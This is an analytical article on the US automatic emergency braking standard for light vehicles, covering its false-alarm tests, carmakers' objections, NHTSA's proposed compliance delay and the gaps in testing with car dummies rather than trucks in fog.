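The benefit depends on the system recognising the vehicle from 146 feet away. In Philadelphia, the stopped Elantra first appeared in the Ford's log at 49 feet. Hitting a truck at 39 mph may also be more dangerous than hitting a car, because the front of the striking car can slide under the truck.

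### The case against needless braking

Standard 127 contains two tests for false alarms, both at 80 km/h in daylight. In one, the car drives over a steel plate 2.4 metres wide, 3.7 metres long and 25 millimetres thick, like those road crews lay over trenches. In the other, it drives between two parked dummy cars 4.5 metres apart. The car fails if AEB adds 0.25 g or more to the driver's own braking. Braking at 0.25 g for one second slows a car by about 9 km/h.

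The plate is a sensible choice because a metal plate caused one case of needless braking in comma.ai's recordings. But two situations are not enough to show how often a car will brake for nothing in ordinary driving. Testers must also avoid driving under bridges, overhead signs and gantries, so the tests can't reveal the false alarms that Ford gave as its reason for ignoring stationary vehicles at high speed.

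Carmakers objected to the standard from the start. In June 2024 their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked NHTSA to reconsider it. Toyota, Volkswagen and the small manufacturer Scuderia Cameron Glickenhaus were among the other petitioners (NHTSA, 2025). After NHTSA left the main requirements in place, the alliance's president, John Bozzella, said the decision would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers", make vehicles more expensive and do little for safety.

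The objection about needless braking has a sound basis. At 50 mph, AEB has to avoid the stopped dummy without the driver's help, so the car must start braking hard about 31 metres away, 1.4 seconds before it would hit the dummy. A driver still has time to swerve at that point, so AEB must sometimes brake while an attentive driver is still planning to change lanes.

In the faster tests, the driver is already braking. This is evidence of a hazard, so software that brakes harder in response is less likely to brake unnecessarily. That evidence is missing when the driver is looking at a phone and hasn't braked.

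Investigations have found needless braking in vehicles already on the road. NHTSA opened one into certain Freightliner trucks in May 2023, after 18 complaints that AEB had activated with no obstacle ahead. Some of the trucks stopped completely in a traffic lane. Land Line's *NHTSA* reports that the case was still open in November 2026, and that truck drivers have also complained of braking set off by overpass shadows or by guardrails on bends. Standard 127 doesn't cover heavy trucks, though another federal agency has been considering AEB rules for them. The complaints, like the reports of Tesla's crashes in poor visibility, don't show how often the problem occurs. The injuries that led to the Zoox recall are stronger evidence that needless braking hurts people.

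Two Tesla drivers died in October 2025 when other vehicles hit their stopped cars on fast roads. On 6 October, a Model 3 stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Seminole County, Florida, and a truck hit it and pushed it into a second truck. On 31 October, another Model 3 stopped on a motorway in Mesa, Arizona, and a Ford pickup hit it from behind. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes how Electrek matched the crashes to Tesla's reports to the regulator, which list driver assistance as engaged and the car's speed as zero.

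Nobody has disclosed why the cars stopped. Tesla blacked out the description of each crash and the software version. A false alarm could have caused either stop, but TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* notes that a driver may have fallen asleep or had a medical emergency, and the system then stopped the car. The crashes are therefore weak evidence about how often AEB brakes without reason. They do show that the danger of a false alarm depends on what the car does next. A car that brakes for half a second and then drives on is in much less danger than one that stays stopped in the lane, where it becomes the same kind of obstacle that the two Fords hit.

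### The regulator's answer and the proposed delay

NHTSA granted only parts of the petitions in its response, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). It clarified the requirements for warning lights and sounds and corrected an error in the test with a hidden pedestrian. It kept the avoidance requirements and the two false-alarm tests.

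On 17 January 2025 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked a federal appeals court in Washington to review the standard. Three days later the new Trump administration told agencies to consider postponing rules that had not yet taken effect, and NHTSA delayed its November 2024 amendments. The court put the case on hold that February at the government's request, and it was still on hold in 2026, according to National Law Review.

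On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to 1 September 2031 for major manufacturers and 1 September 2032 for small ones. NHTSA calls this an extension in its press release, but the 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts the change. The public has 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register. The proposal would also clarify how far test speeds may vary and set out how to check that AEB detects its own malfunctions.

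NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology had "not progressed as much as expected". In its notice, the agency warned that manufacturers might be unable to certify some vehicles and so could not legally sell them. It has also asked for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking. The request suggests NHTSA now takes the objection more seriously than it did in 2024, or at least thinks it lacks the evidence to settle the matter.

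Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary. The group, an alliance of insurers and safety, consumer and medical organisations, points out that manufacturers already had more than five years to prepare and that 90% of new cars have some form of AEB. It also finds the delay hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to deploy autonomous vehicles faster, since these vehicles rely on automatic braking.

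The 90% figure is compatible with NHTSA's concern, because a car can have AEB and still fail the new tests. But if NHTSA's estimate of 360 lives a year is the number saved over the lifetime of one year's new cars, delaying the standard by two years would mean about 720 more deaths over the lifetimes of the exempted cars. The number would be lower if some manufacturers met the standard early, or if cars rushed to meet it would have caused crashes by braking needlessly.

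### A car dummy and a slow truck in fog

The standard's tests reproduce only the speed of a slow truck in fog, which differs from the test dummy in several other ways. In one test, a car travelling at up to 100 km/h approaches a dummy moving at 20 km/h. This is a reasonable check that the software doesn't discard slow vehicles along with the background. The test is easier than a real road because, apart from the dummies, the site must have no stationary objects within 7.4 metres of the car's path.

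The standard sets no requirement for trucks. It defines a "lead vehicle" as the test dummy, facing the same way in the same lane, so even the general duty to brake at up to 90.1 mph is defined in terms of that dummy. The definition excludes a trailer broadside across the road, as at Delray Beach. IIHS's track tests suggest that good results with a car dummy may not carry over to trucks. All five cars tested had top ratings with a car dummy, but as a group they warned less often about trailers and buses.

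Testers may not run the tests in rain, fog or smoke, or while driving towards a low sun. The standard requires AEB to detect any loss of performance caused solely by an obstructed sensor and to alert the driver. This requirement covers dirt on a camera but probably not fog.

If a car passes 20 runs with the stopped dummy, its true failure rate under those conditions could still be as high as about 14%. Those runs set no limit on its failure rate for a truck in fog, which could be 5% or 95% without changing the test result.

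The standard could still help indirectly. To stop for the dummy from higher speeds, a car has to recognise it from further away. A better camera or radar should also detect trucks from further away. The gain would be smaller if manufacturers met the standard mainly by training their software on the dummy's appearance.

Kidd has called for tests with a variety of targets. A soft dummy shaped like the back of a trailer would let testers measure braking without risking the car. They could use it in daylight before attempting tests in fog, which are harder because the fog must be the same for every run. A fog test would also need a false-alarm test, with a bridge over an empty road in the same fog. Otherwise a car could pass the test by braking for every stationary radar echo.
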